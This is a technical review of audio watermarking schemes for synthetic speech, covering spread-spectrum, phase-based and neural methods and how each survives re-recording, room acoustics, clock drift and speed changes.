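The embedder takes a set of uncorrelated patterns, assigns one to each block in a group, then repeats the group. In the paper's illustration, six patterns appear twice each, in 12 blocks. The patterns occupy only the middle frequencies, where filtering and compression do less damage, and their strength rises and falls with the loudness of the block.

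Before adding a pattern, the embedder removes whatever part of the original audio already resembles it:

x̃ = x − ⟨x, v⟩v + ηv

where v is the pattern, scaled to length 1. Suppose a block of audio is (3, 1, 2, 0) and the mark is again (1, 1, 1, 1). Their correlation is 6. Subtracting 1.5 from each number leaves (1.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1.5), which has a correlation of zero with the mark. The audio can then no longer pass for the mark or cancel it. A room that only changed signs would preserve this, since self-correlation squares the signs away. A real room also makes some frequencies louder than others, which brings part of the overlap back.

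Another weakness of self-correlation is that ordinary sounds also repeat. A sustained chord is much the same in two successive blocks, so it produces a high score even without a watermark. To prevent this, the embedder multiplies the pattern in each block by +1 or −1, following a random sequence that the detector knows.

Suppose the detector compares four pairs of blocks. A chord contributes 6 to each pair's product, and the mark adds 4 if the two blocks have the same sign or subtracts 4 if they have opposite signs. If the signs match only in the first and third pairs, the products are 10, 2, 10 and 2. The detector reverses the sign of the second and fourth products and adds all four, which gives 10 − 2 + 10 − 2 = 16. The chord cancels out, leaving the mark's contribution of 4 × 4. Without the mark, the total would be zero. With a random sequence of signs, the cancellation is only approximate,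 but it improves as the number of pairs grows.

The complete score is a sum over all pairs of blocks, a and b, that carry the same pattern:

ρ = Σ s_a · s_b · ⟨y_a, y_b⟩ ÷ (‖y_a‖ · ‖y_b‖)

The s values are the signs. Dividing by the size of each block keeps loud passages from dominating. Ten repeats of a pattern give 45 pairs, while two repeats give only one.

Finally, the detector needs a threshold, which cannot be fixed because the score depends on the room. It takes the average and standard deviation of the scores over a stretch of recording without a mark. It subtracts that average from later scores, smooths them over a short window and reports a mark if the result exceeds, for example, three standard deviations. Tai and Mansour set the threshold well above the noise floor "over a long period of time", but a three-second clip has very little audio for measuring that floor.

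The detector outputs only a yes or no. Tai and Mansour point out that different patterns and sign sequences could distinguish several sources. However, the detector would have to test for each of them, and their experiments do not measure how reliably it could read an identifier.

### Misalignment and clock drift

The detector still works if its estimate of where a block begins is off by up to about half the block's length, or about 5 milliseconds either way for 10-millisecond blocks. The same error affects both blocks of a pair, so it behaves like one more delay in the room. The detector can therefore search in steps of several milliseconds instead of testing every sample.

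Clock drift is harder to tolerate because it affects the two blocks differently. At 100 ppm, two blocks one second apart are misaligned by 0.1 milliseconds. This is half a cycle at 5 kHz, enough to turn a positive product negative. At 300 ppm, the same thing happens at about 1.7 kHz. The misalignment is smaller when the blocks are closer together.

The two versions of the paper give different limits for clock drift. In the revised version, a one-second watermark withstands drift of up to about 300 ppm. In the version on Amazon's research site, Tai and Mansour report good performance up to 100 ppm, say that sensitivity to drift is a bottleneck for long blocks, and recommend shorter ones. Consumer clocks can be off by a few hundred ppm, so the lower limit would exclude some ordinary pairs of devices.

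### What the Amazon tests measured

To measure detection, Tai and Mansour added about 600 marks, one every four seconds, to the 41 minutes of audio they had used to count false alarms. They then applied the reverberation filters from their 12 room conditions. Their main results are receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves, which plot the share of marks detected against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes.

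| Test | Result | Form in which the paper gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the matching part of the original audio, tried on more than 1,000 pieces with simulated reverberation | Better detection than with an ordinary spread-spectrum mark | Curves |
| 12 room conditions, no clock drift | Almost perfect detection if the mark lasts longer than 0.8 seconds | Curves, averaged over the rooms |
| Rooms with clock drift, one-second mark | Robust to about 300 ppm | Curves |
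| Live demonstration with a consumer loudspeaker and microphone, beyond 20 feet (6 metres), with household noise | "Almost perfect" | General words |
| Ten expert listeners | Marked audio indistinguishable from the original | General words |
| Filtering and MP3 compression | The usual robustness of spread-spectrum marks | General words |

The room test supports the central argument, since the filters came from real rooms and the detector had no information about them. But the result is an average over 12 conditions, so detection could still fail often in one room. Even zero false alarms in 41 minutes would be consistent with a true rate of about four an hour. Tai and Mansour also do not say how much of the audio was speech.

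Measured filters were already an established way to test such systems. *Simulating large scale acoustic path benchmarking* (Arnold, Baum and colleagues, 2012) used them to run large-scale automated tests. A filter reproduces a room's echoes, but not the noise of a passing car or the distortion of an overloaded loudspeaker.

The live demonstration covered the whole path from playback to re-recording, including real devices and noise, at a greater distance than the 5 metres in Wen and colleagues' tests. The paper doesn't give the number of trials or the detection rate. With those figures, the demonstration would be the most relevant evidence for re-recorded speech. Only the Amazon-hosted version describes the distance and the result. The revised version mentions the demonstration but omits both.

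### Storing bits in changes of phase

Comparing a recording with itself can also be used to convey a message. *Audio watermarking for acoustic propagation in reverberant environments* (Del Galdo, Borsum and colleagues, 2011) describes a blind watermark for sound that travels from a loudspeaker to a mobile phone, and reports that it withstood reverberation, movement, microphone noise and interfering sounds. Some of the same engineers explain a closely related design in a patent application for the German research organisation Fraunhofer, *Watermark generator, watermark decoder, method for providing a watermark signal* (Wabnik, Grill and colleagues, 2011).

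Their embedder adds a faint wave in each of several frequency bands and stores a bit in the change of phase from one symbol to the next, which is either 0 or 180 degrees. If two successive symbols have phases of 0 and 180 degrees and the room shifts that band by 70 degrees, the microphone picks up 70 and 250 degrees, which still differ by 180. The decoder compares symbols separately in each band because the room shifts each band by a different amount.

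Comparing neighbouring symbols also limits the effect of clock drift. If each symbol lasts about 40 milliseconds and the bands lie between 1.5 and 6 kHz, a drift of 300 ppm shifts the phase by at most 26 degrees between symbols, well below the 90 degrees at which a bit becomes ambiguous. Moving the phone towards the loudspeaker at 10 centimetres per second has about the same effect. At a walking pace of one metre per second, the phase would shift by about 250 degrees at 6 kHz and about 60 degrees at 1.5 kHz, so the low bands would be readable but the high ones would not.

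Long symbols help with echoes because a reflection that arrives well within a 40-millisecond symbol overlaps with that symbol and can add to its energy. With short symbols, the reflection would land on the next one. The decoder also tolerates a misalignment of about a quarter of a symbol, or 10 milliseconds. Synchronisation takes up no extra audio because the embedder multiplies a known sequence into the message bits, whereas the synchronisation code in Xiang and Huang's scheme occupied almost half the capacity.

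Such long symbols are hard to hide in speech. Wabnik and colleagues note that speech generally changes faster than a 40-millisecond symbol, so a mark that a vowel conceals at the start of the symbol may be audible at the end. Their embedder therefore also analyses the audio in shorter windows and can use whichever analysis sets the lower limit on the mark's loudness. This protects sound quality but makes the mark weaker. In *A robust audio watermarking system for acoustic channels*, Bliem, Del Galdo and colleagues (2013) later developed the approach with a sparse set of carrier frequencies, and again used listening tests to check that people could not hear the mark.

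### When noise is the problem

Arnold, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *A Phase-Based Audio Watermarking System Robust to Acoustic Path Propagation*, complained that researchers only occasionally tested watermarks through air and rarely published their programs. They released the source code of their basic scheme and extended it with a model of hearing, a method of resynchronisation and a better correlation detector. They report that the full system's watermarks survived being played through air.

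The scheme shifts the phase of each frequency as far towards a reference angle as it can without the change becoming audible. According to a later patent, Thomson Licensing's *Method and apparatus for increasing the strength of phase-based watermarking*, it typically uses frequencies from 500 Hz to 11 kHz, since people hear phase changes too easily below that range and phases vary too much above it. The patent also describes such a mark as very difficult to detect after loudspeaker playback in a noisy place. Noise masks the quiet parts of the spectrum, and changing their phase doesn't make them louder.

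Thomson Licensing proposes amplifying these frequencies as well as changing their phase. It also suggests strengthening the mark in noisy surroundings, because noise that hides the mark from a detector also hides it from listeners. This works for equipment that adds the watermark during playback and can measure the room's noise, but a speech generator has to mark the file before anyone knows where it will be played.

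### Patterns of loudness

*An audio watermarking method robust against time- and frequency-fluctuation* (Tachibana, Shimizu and colleagues at IBM in Tokyo, 2001) hides the watermark in small changes in loudness rather than in phase. The embedder divides music into tiles, each covering a narrow band of frequencies for a short time. A secret random pattern determines whether the first half of a tile becomes slightly louder and the second half slightly quieter, or the reverse. The detector measures how loudness changes within each tile and correlates the changes with the pattern.

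To do this, it subtracts the logarithm of one magnitude from that of another about 23 milliseconds away. The group introduced the subtraction to suppress the music, but it should also suppress a room's steady effect. If the room multiplies both magnitudes by α, then

log(αa₁) − log(αa₂) = log a₁ − log a₂

and α disappears. Echoes can still blur the boundary between the two halves of a tile.

The design was meant to withstand changes of speed. Playing audio 1% too fast moves a 1 kHz tone by 10 Hz and a 10 kHz tone by 100 Hz, so the tiles are wider at high frequencies to keep a similar share of each tile matched to the pattern. Tachibana and colleagues tested ten 100-second pieces of music, with a 64-bit message in every 30 seconds. The detector read every message after they stretched or shortened the music by 4%, and after simulated tape flutter. It read 90% of messages after they raised the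 pitch by 4% and 83% after they lowered it by 4%. A change of 4% is more than a hundred times the clock drift in the Amazon tests. The detector also read 97% of messages after a strong artificial echo and 87% after they added noise at −30 dB. The group says the mark also survives conversion to analog and back, but gives no detection rate.

*Sonic Watermarking* (Tachibana, 2004) adapted this method to catch people who secretly recorded concerts. A live performance has no file to mark, so a computer analyzed the music, calculated a suitable watermark and played it through a separate loudspeaker about 18 milliseconds later. The two sounds mixed in the air. Because a loudspeaker can't remove sound, the mark could only make tiles louder, and it had to be stronger than a digital one.

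For the tests, Tachibana calculated the watermarks in advance and played them alongside recorded music in a soundproof room. Each 30-second window carried a 64-bit message, which error correction had expanded to 448 bits.

| Music | Messages read when a computer mixed the mark in | Messages read when the mark mixed in air |
|---|---|---|
| Popular | 100% | 96% |
| Orchestral | 100% | 99% |
| Solo instruments | 99% | 60% |

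Tachibana attributes the low figure for solo instruments to silent or nearly silent passages, where the mark was weak enough for background noise to destroy it even in a quiet room (28 decibels). Digital echoes of up to 100 milliseconds, added after recording, made little further difference. MP3 compression at 48 kilobits per second reduced the figure for solo instruments to 37%.

Tachibana did not test speech, but the pauses in speech make it more like a solo instrument than a pop song. Eighteen listeners rated the sound quality "excellent" when the delay was no more than 20 milliseconds, although the marks were audible. The experiments did not include changes in speed or pitch.

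### Following a mark through a damaged recording

The methods so far mostly deal with how the room affects a mark. In *Insertion, deletion robust audio watermarking*, Nadeau and Sharma (2013) focused on detecting a mark after someone has cut pieces out of a recording or inserted new ones. Long spread-spectrum blocks are easier to distinguish from noise, but a cut is more likely to split them. They used short blocks and looked for the whole sequence at once.

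The detector first calculates how well each block matches the recording at each moment. It then fills in a table whose entry Q(j, t) is the best total score for placing the first j blocks in the audio up to time t. To calculate an entry, it compares three possibilities:

- The latest sample is inserted audio, so the detector moves on by one sample.
- Block j is missing, so the detector skips it.
- Block j ends here, so the detector adds its match to the best score for the earlier blocks.

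It keeps the highest of the three, and at the end it works backwards through the table to recover the position of each block. This method, called dynamic programming, finds the best arrangement without testing every combination of cuts and insertions, because each entry reuses earlier results.

The search always finds a best arrangement, even in audio without a watermark. Nadeau and Sharma therefore embed three overlapping marks and accept a detection only if at least three blocks in a row have the expected spacing. On six music clips, with 30 trials each, this method made several orders of magnitude fewer errors than an ordinary spread-spectrum detector. The program typically took ten times as long to run as the audio took to play.

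These tests used cuts, insertions and MP3 compression, without a loudspeaker or a microphone. Nadeau and Sharma found that their correlations withstood a delay but not time-stretching, so they did not test for stretching. Clock drift may still be manageable, because they tuned the detector for blocks of about 1,150 samples, and at 100 ppm a block of that length stretches by only about a tenth of a sample. In 2017 Nadeau and Sharma published a watermark designed for resynchronisation after analog playback. Tai and Mansour cite it as work that treats synchronisation separately from reverberation, and they later used dynamic programming themselves to reduce their search by a factor of ten.

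The search also improves security. Nadeau and Sharma warn that repeating a fixed synchronisation code can help an attacker estimate the mark and subtract it. Kirovski and Malvar (2003) had already designed countermeasures against such estimation in *Spread-Spectrum Watermarking of Audio Signals*. The concern also applies to Tai and Mansour's repeated patterns. Their random signs prevent an attacker from recovering a pattern by simply averaging the blocks, but Tai and Mansour report no test against deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

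### Cinavia and the length of a clip

The film industry has relied on Cinavia, a watermark from the American company Verance that can pass through air. Film distributors put the mark into cinema soundtracks, and since 2012 all new consumer Blu-ray players have had to include a Cinavia detector. If a player finds the cinema mark on a disc, it treats the disc as a recording made in a cinema and stops playback. Verance says the mark survives recording through a microphone, and designed it to withstand speed changes of up to 10%. A false alarm would interrupt a film that the customer had paid for, so manufacturers are unlikely to have accepted a detector that often raised them.

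However, Cinavia's mark carries only three bits in every 15 seconds. At that rate, a 32-bit identifier would take 160 seconds. The three-second clip "Please make the transfer before noon" lasts a fifth of the time Cinavia needs for three bits. The embedder also skips passages where the soundtrack is too quiet to hide the mark, and a phone recording of one person talking has many of those.

A two-hour film contains 480 15-second stretches. If a detector could read the mark in only one in twenty of them, it would still find it about 24 times. Cinavia's use in Blu-ray players is therefore evidence that a detector can find a mark somewhere in a long soundtrack, which is much easier than finding it in one particular sentence.

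The IBM systems also do not fit a short clip, because both spread their 64 bits over 30 seconds. Tai and Mansour's mark needs only about one second, but it carries no message. It could show that a voice came from a marked generator, but not which customer requested it.

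## How synthetic speech is marked today

Most current speech watermarks use neural networks trained to hide a mark that survives what people do to files online, such as compressing them, editing them and adding noise. Their designers were less concerned with how a room changes the sound when a file is played aloud. Post-hoc schemes add the mark to finished audio, while generation-time schemes add it as the speech is produced.

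### Training against simulated damage

During training, a neural scheme usually has a distortion layer between its embedder and its detector. In each step, the embedder marks a clip, the distortion layer damages it in a randomly chosen way, and the detector tries to find or read the mark. The training program calculates one penalty for detection errors and another for audible changes, then adjusts both networks slightly to reduce the total. After many thousands of steps, the developers keep only the embedder and detector.

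To adjust the embedder, the program must calculate how a small change in the marked audio would have affected the detector's output. It can do this for noise and filters but not for MP3 compression, which rounds values. In *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) compress the audio before it reaches the detector, but calculate the correction to the embedder as if the compression had changed nothing.

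The two penalties can also conflict. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *WavMark* that a network had trouble learning when it faced every distortion and a strict limit on audible changes from the start. They trained theirs first without distortions, then with them, and finally with a much higher penalty for audible changes.

Training prepares the networks only for the distortions in the distortion layer. If none of them removes the high frequencies, for example, nothing in training prevents the embedder from putting the whole mark there. San Roman and colleagues tested two schemes, AudioSeal and WavMark, with harsher filters than either was trained on. A filter that removed everything below 1,500 Hz reduced AudioSeal's accuracy to 61%, where guessing gives 50%, and left WavMark's at 100%. A filter that removed everything above 500 Hz left AudioSeal's accuracy at 99% and reduced WavMark's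 to 50%.

Noise gives a similar result. Chen and colleagues trained WavMark with noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 34.5 dB. Xiang measured louder noise, at ratios of 15 to 30 dB, after conversion by a sound card. Lee, Jeong and Liu (2026), in *Tokens Change, Structure Endures*, later tested WavMark on speech from three generators. They detected the mark in 61% to 75% of clips with white noise at 30 dB, but in 7% or fewer at 20 dB. Re-recording through a cable might therefore be enough to damage the mark, although a sound card's noise may not have the same spectrum as white noise.

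### AudioSeal

AudioSeal, which San Roman and colleagues developed at Meta and two French research institutions, adds a faint waveform to speech. Its detector estimates the probability that this watermark is present in each sample of a recording, at 16,000 samples per second.

The team trained the detector to locate the mark by removing it from parts of the training clips. In each one-second clip, the training program picked five stretches of a tenth of a second. It replaced a stretch with the original, unmarked audio 40% of the time, with silence 20% of the time, and with audio from another clip 20% of the time. Otherwise it left the mark in place. The detector had to identify the audio samples that still carried the mark.

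With this design, the detector evaluates each moment separately, so it doesn't have to search for a starting point. By default, it reports a mark if the average probability over the clip exceeds 0.5. It can also locate the marked part of a longer recording. When one second in ten carried the mark, the overlap between the detected and true stretches scored 0.99 out of 1, but an appendix gives 0.80 for what appears to be the same test.

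AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit message. The detector produces 16 more outputs for each sample, averages them over the samples it classifies as marked, and picks the registered identifier that differs from the decoded message in the fewest bits. With 10,000 possible identifiers, it detected and correctly attributed an average of 56% of five-second clips across a range of edits. About 12% of the clips it detected received the wrong identifier.

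The distortion layer included an echo and speeds between 0.9 and 1.1 times the original, but no room responses.

### WavMark

WavMark, from Microsoft Research Asia and Renmin University of China, hides 32 bits in each second of audio. It uses one network for both jobs, running it forwards to embed the message and backwards to read it. The network has eight blocks, each of which combines the audio's spectrogram x with a version of the message m that has been expanded to the same size:

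x′ = x + φ(m)

m′ = m · exp(σ(ρ(x′))) + η(x′)

Here φ, ρ and η are small networks, and σ keeps its output between 0 and 1. Given x′ and m′, a program can undo the block exactly by subtracting η(x′) from m′ and dividing by the exponential to get m, then subtracting φ(m) from x′ to get x. But the embedder releases only the audio and discards the final m′. The detector replaces m′ with random noise, so it can't recover the message exactly by arithmetic, and training has to make the message readable from the audio alone.

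The detector tries to read the message at 20 positions in each second of the recording. The first 10 bits of the message are a fixed pattern, and a match shows that the detector has found a message. The other 22 bits can hold an identifier. Chen and colleagues shifted the audio by up to a tenth of a second during training, so the detector needs only an approximate starting point.

A 10-bit pattern is short enough to appear by chance in such a search. If unmarked audio produced random bits, an exact match would occur once in 1,024 tries, or about once every 51 seconds. San Roman and colleagues found that the bits were not random. On 10,000 unmarked clips, the detector's outputs averaged about 0.38 instead of 0.5, which favoured zeros. They attribute such errors to training without unmarked audio, and warn that a false-alarm rate calculated by assuming random bits can be far too low.

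Chen and colleagues also compared the sliding search with a conventional synchronisation code, using 200 three-second clips that each contained one marked second. Across their tests, the bit error rate averaged 3.1% with the search, 11.8% with the code, and 2.6% when they gave the detector the correct position. After a 10% change of speed, the error rate was 6.5% with the search and 42.7% with the code.

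This shows that a weak synchronisation code can prevent a stronger message from being recovered, but it is limited evidence about Xiang and Huang's design. Their code was longer than the 12-bit code in this test and had to withstand far less stretch. It also used the same embedding method as the message, whereas the code in this test used a different one.

WavMark's distortion layer contained ten kinds of damage, including playback at 0.9 and 1.1 times the original speed. It included a single echo, delayed by 100 milliseconds and at 0.3 times the original volume, but no room responses. Such an echo changes the strength of a steady tone by at most 30%, so it can't reverse the tone's sign the way strong reflections can in Tai and Mansour's model of a room.

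Pauses in speech are another difficulty. Chen and colleagues found that the mark was audible as noise in complete silence and recommend leaving silent segments unmarked. In Lee and colleagues' tests, WavMark left 67 of 600 spoken answers without a mark.

### Timbre watermarking

In *Detecting Voice Cloning Attacks via Timbre Watermarking* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), some of the researchers who had built DeAR, the network trained for re-recording, addressed a different threat, voice cloning. They wanted to mark a real person's published recordings so that the mark would reappear in any voice clone trained on them.

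The embedder places the message in the speech's spectrum and repeats it over time, so each part of the recording contains the whole message. The detector can combine these parts without knowing where the recording begins. The distortion layer imitates the processing steps that voice-cloning programs share, which do not include room acoustics or changes in playback speed.

### Marking speech during synthesis

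A post-hoc embedder is a separate program, so whoever runs the generator can leave it out. *NeuMark-Native* (Wu, Huang and Toda, 2026) gives this as a reason to build the watermark into synthesis.

Speech generators usually work in stages, so designers can add a mark at several points. Many generators first turn text into a mel-spectrogram, a chart of the energy in a few dozen frequency bands over time. A second network, the vocoder, turns the chart into sound. Other generators produce tokens, numbered codes that a neural codec's decoder turns into sound.

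Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MelShield*, add the mark to the mel-spectrogram. Their method is a form of spread-spectrum watermarking and needs no training. A secret key generates a random pattern S_j of +1s and −1s for each message bit. The embedder keeps the pattern as it is for a 1 and reverses its signs for a 0, then combines the patterns for all L bits:

W = (1/√L) · Σ d_j · S_j

where d_j is +1 or −1. It adds a weak copy of W to the middle frequency bands. To read the message, the provider calculates the suspect recording's mel-spectrogram, subtracts a stored copy of the unmarked original, and correlates the remainder with each pattern. A positive result is a 1 and a negative result a 0.

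MelShield is therefore not blind. A speech provider can keep a spectrogram of everything it generates, but it must then work out which one to compare with a suspicious recording. Subtracting the stored spectrogram also doesn't remove the changes that a loudspeaker and room make to the speech. These changes should mostly cancel out when the detector correlates them with random patterns, though less completely in a short clip. Jin and colleagues list reverberation among the changes that a mark should survive, but their robustness tables cover only echo, noise, filtering, compression and similar processing, not playback through air or changes of speed.

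In *VocBulwark*, Liu, Li and Yin (2026) mark speech inside the vocoder. They leave the vocoder unchanged and attach a small network that adds the same message to the vocoder's internal representation of every frame. The detector analyses the audio at three time scales and pools the results over the whole clip, so it doesn't need to find where the message starts. They trained the system on eight mild distortions, including an echo, but not on speed changes or room responses.

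Even so, VocBulwark's detector read more than 99.9% of bits correctly at both 0.9 and 1.1 times the original speed with a vocoder called DiffWave. Repeating the message in every frame apparently made up for the missing training. With another vocoder, HiFi-GAN, the detector read 99% of bits correctly at 0.9 times the original speed but 86% at 1.1 times, which would leave about 14 errors in a 100-bit message. The main tests did not include playback through air.

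NeuMark-Native works with codec tokens. The codec describes each short frame of speech with several layers of tokens. The first layer gives a rough approximation, and each of the others corrects some of the remaining error. Wu and colleagues add a 16-bit message to all the layers before the decoder produces sound. They trained with 11 kinds of signal processing, including echo and speed changes, and with a neural codec.

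The detector found the mark in 96% of clips on average in tests with the same 11 kinds of processing, with a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%. Wu and colleagues used no room responses and did not play the speech aloud. Their generator was also poor by current standards. A speech recogniser got about 36% of the words wrong even before they added a mark.

### A mark in the choice of tokens

Lee and colleagues' own scheme, Redwing, changes which tokens the generator chooses. A generator normally gives each possible token a score, then picks one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. Redwing assigns each token a value and uses a secret key to label each frame plus or minus. It raises the scores of high-value tokens in plus frames and of low-value tokens in minus frames.

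The detector converts the recording back into tokens, looks up a value h for each one, and checks whether the values rise and fall with the key's signs, b:

Z = Σ b·h ÷ √(Σ h²)

Suppose the signs for four frames are +, −, + and −, and the values are 2, −1, 1 and −2. The numerator is 6 and the denominator is √10, so Z is 1.9. If the same pattern repeats over 16 frames, Z rises to 24 ÷ √40 = 3.8. In tests with a dialogue generator called Moshi, the detector reported a mark only when the score was above 2.94.

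Real tokens match the signs less consistently, partly because converting tokens to sound and back replaces some of them with others. Lee and colleagues counted these replacements in 20 hours of speech and gave similar values to tokens that often replace each other. On undamaged speech from Moshi, their detector, which reports only whether the mark is present, found it in every answer longer than eight seconds but in only 76% of answers lasting three to four seconds.

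Alignment is a more serious problem for re-recorded speech. Each of Moshi's frames lasts 80 milliseconds, and the detector tries offsets of up to two whole frames, but a phone recording can start anywhere within a frame. Lee and colleagues suggest that the detector could also try fractions of a frame but have not tested this. Clock drift should matter much less, since a difference of 300 ppm shifts a 16-second recording by only about 5 milliseconds.

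### Simulated rooms and timing changes

Lee and colleagues compared Redwing with AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre on 600 answers from Moshi, applying each change in software. They set each threshold so that at most 1% of a separate set of unmarked, undamaged answers exceeded it.

| Change to the audio | AudioSeal | WavMark | Timbre | Redwing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 89% | 100% | 95% |
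| Reverberation lasting 0.6 s | 100% | 89% | 100% | 94% |
| White noise at 20 dB | 100% | 3% | 31% | 87% |
| Time shift of 20 ms | 100% | 89% | 100% | 25% |
| Half of the clip removed | 83% | 79% | 100% | 2% |
| Speed raised by 1% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 17% |
| Speed raised by 5% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

WavMark could not exceed 89% because it left some answers unmarked. Reverberation time is how long the reverberation takes to fade by 60 dB.

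Simulated reverberation barely affected the watermarks, even those not trained on room responses. Those had been trained on echo, which may have been enough to prepare them. But this test applied reverberation alone, whereas Wen and colleagues used real loudspeakers and microphones and reached a much less favourable conclusion.

Lee and colleagues' results for speed conflict with those of AudioSeal's developers, San Roman and colleagues, who report 99% accuracy on audio played 25% faster, well outside its training range. Two other teams' results were closer to Lee and colleagues'. *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) reports that a 5% speed-up made AudioSeal's output too noisy to rely on as a synchronisation signal for another watermark. In Liu and colleagues' tests of VocBulwark, AudioSeal's bit accuracy was 56% at 0.9 times the original speed and 51% at 1.1 times.

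Part of the disagreement over AudioSeal may come from the choice of threshold. For each kind of damage, San Roman and colleagues used the threshold that best separated marked from unmarked clips. Lee and colleagues kept the same threshold throughout. If a speed change lowers every clip's score, the marked clips can all fall below a fixed threshold even though they still score higher than unmarked ones. A fixed threshold is more realistic for an investigator, who usually doesn't know what has happened to a recording.

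This can't explain WavMark's results as easily. Chen and colleagues report a bit error rate of about 5% after a 10% change in speed, while Lee and colleagues detected almost no watermarks after a 1% change. The two teams may have changed the speed in different ways. Some software stretches speech without altering its pitch, whereas playing the samples faster or slower, as happens with clock drift, shifts every frequency.

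A rise in pitch may also explain why Timbre survived a 1% change but not a 5% one, because repeating the message over time does not correct a shift in frequency. Lee and colleagues also shifted the pitch by one semitone, about 6%, and detected almost none of the post-hoc marks.

Even the 1% change is large compared with ordinary playback, at nearly eight times the largest that Xiang and Huang measured in sound cards. These results therefore do not show that clock drift would break AudioSeal or WavMark.

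### Marks in commercial use

Google DeepMind announced an audio version of its SynthID watermark in November 2023, for music from its Lyria generator. The company claimed that the mark was inaudible and remained detectable after added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed. The announcement did not mention playback through a loudspeaker and gave no error rates. Google has not released the audio detector for others to run. In 2025 it announced a web portal for checking files and opened a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers. Users of such a service can submit re-recorded clips but can't choose the threshold or see the detector's scores.

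Resemble AI makes similar claims for PerTh, short for "perceptual threshold". In its documentation for Chatterbox, the company claims nearly 100% detection accuracy after MP3 compression, audio editing and "common manipulations", but does not specify whether these include re-recording. Unlike Google, Resemble has published a version of its embedder and detector, so outsiders can test whether the watermark is still detectable after marked speech is played aloud and re-recorded.

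Outsiders can test AudioSeal too, because Meta has released its code and trained networks. But public access also helps people who want to remove a mark. San Roman and colleagues showed that an attacker with the detector could add calculated noise that raised its error rate by about 80% while keeping the speech quality high. Attackers without the detector had to damage the speech much more. The team recommends publishing the training code but keeping secret the weights of a deployed detector, which are the numbers it learned in training. Outsiders could then train and test their own copy, but they couldn't test the detector a company actually uses.

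## The case for training a network on the re-recording chain

Most current neural watermarks for speech leave room acoustics out of their training. Liu and colleagues put a simulated loudspeaker, room and microphone into the distortion layer of DeAR, which they released in 2022 and presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2023. DeAR is an old design, and they built it for music, but it remains the clearest statement of the view that a network can learn the whole re-recording chain. They also tested it with real playback.

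Designers of conventional watermarks look for a property of audio that conversion leaves unchanged and hide the message in it. Xiang and Huang, for example, used relative loudness. Liu and colleagues argue that playback through air changes audio in too many ways to find such a property by hand. A network can search for one itself if its training includes realistic distortion.

### How DeAR works

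The embedder splits the audio once with a wavelet transform, into a low-frequency half and a high-frequency half. At a sampling rate of 44.1 kHz, the low half runs from zero to about 11 kHz, a far wider band than the 345 Hz that Xiang and Huang kept after six splits. A network then calculates a faint signal from the low-frequency coefficients A and the message w, and adds it to the coefficients:

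A′ = A + S · En(A, w)

En is the embedding network and S is the strength of the mark, normally 1. Recombining A′ with the untouched high half gives the marked audio. To read the message, the detector splits the recording the same way and passes the low half to a second network, which outputs a number for each bit. Training pushes these numbers towards +1 or −1.

The total penalty during training is

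L = 150 · L_e + L_w + 0.01 · L_d

L_e is the average squared change to the coefficients, and L_w is the average squared error in the message. L_d is a penalty for marks that a third network can detect by comparing marked and unmarked audio. The changes to the coefficients are very small numbers, so the factor of 150 doesn't mean that a quiet mark matters 150 times as much as a readable one.

The training program imitates re-recording in three steps between embedding the watermark and reading it. The first step adds reverberation, using impulse responses that researchers measured with four microphones in a Bell Labs chamber with adjustable acoustics. For each clip, the program picks one response at random and adds up delayed copies of the audio in the proportions that the response specifies. If the response is (1, 0, 0.5), the direct sound arrives at full strength and a reflection follows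 two samples later at half strength, so audio with the values 4, 2, 0, 0 becomes 4, 2, 2, 1.

Next, the program applies the 1 to 4 kHz filter that simulates the loudspeaker and microphone. This makes the embedder less likely to rely on the rest of its 11 kHz range.

Finally, the program adds random noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 to 25 dB. This noise has at least nine times the energy of the noise in WavMark's training and is within the range Xiang measured for sound cards. All three steps consist of multiplication and addition, so gradients can pass through them directly during training, without the workaround that MP3 compression needs.

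### The playback test

Liu and colleagues trained DeAR on 12,000 pieces of music and tested it on 200 others. Each test clip lasted about 11 seconds and carried 100 bits, or roughly 9 bits per second. They played the clips through a consumer loudspeaker and recorded them with a consumer microphone. They also tested the 2019 patchwork method of Liu, Huang and Huang for comparison, using a watermark of about the same strength.

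| Distance | Bits read correctly, DeAR | Bits read correctly, patchwork method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 99.18% | 77.09% |
| 20 cm | 98.55% | 82.64% |
| 50 cm | 93.40% | 74.76% |
| 100 cm | 92.68% | 66.02% |

DeAR made about one error per message at 5 cm and seven at one metre. Error-correcting bits could repair this many errors but would reduce the payload. The result at one metre is the most relevant for a phone on a meeting table.

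DeAR beat one conventional method in the comparison, but that doesn't show that networks beat conventional methods in general. For instance, a conventional scheme from He et al. (2022) had an error rate of only 4% after re-recording, though at an unstated distance.

All 200 clips carried the same 100-bit message. A network can be biased towards a 0 or a 1 at particular positions, as San Roman and colleagues found with WavMark. A single message may match or conflict with those biases, so random messages would have been a better test.

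Liu and colleagues also varied the strength of the mark after training. At half strength, the mark's signal-to-noise ratio rose from 25.9 to 31.9 dB and accuracy at 5 cm fell from 99.2% to 94.8%. At one-fifth strength, the ratio was 39.8 dB and accuracy was 79.6%. They did not run a listening test, so the ratios show how much the embedder changed the music but not whether anyone could hear the change.

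### What each part of the simulation contributes

To find out which steps mattered, Liu and colleagues retrained the network three times, leaving out one step each time. They also repeated the recordings with an iPhone 12 Pro.

| Training | Bits read correctly, microphone | Bits read correctly, iPhone |
|---|---|---|
| Complete simulation | 99.18% | 98.57% |
| Without reverberation | 73.63% | 66.17% |
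| Without the filter | 98.52% | 92.64% |
| Without noise | 75.80% | 75.25% |

Simulated reverberation made the largest difference, which is surprising because a microphone 5 cm away picks up almost only direct sound. This may be because a measured impulse response also includes the effects of the loudspeaker and microphone used to measure it. Training on many responses could therefore make a network robust to devices with an uneven frequency response as well as to rooms. The filter hardly mattered with the microphone but made a difference of six percentage points with the iPhone, so a test with only the microphone would have underestimated its effect.

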